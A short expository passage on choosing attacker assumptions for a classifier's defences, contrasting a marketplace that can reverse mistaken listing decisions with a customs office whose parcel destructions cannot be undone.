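The strongest plausible attacker is the right assumption for anyone who sells a defence to customers they will never meet, or whose system could cause irreversible harm. A company deciding what to do this quarter about one service can instead assume that attackers have only the access people have now, provided that it can measure that access, would notice a change, and could reverse a bad decision by the model. The marketplace, for example, can take down a listing that its classifier should have blocked. If the same classifier decided which parcels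 a customs office destroyed, the office would need to assume the strongest plausible attacker, because it could not reverse those decisions.
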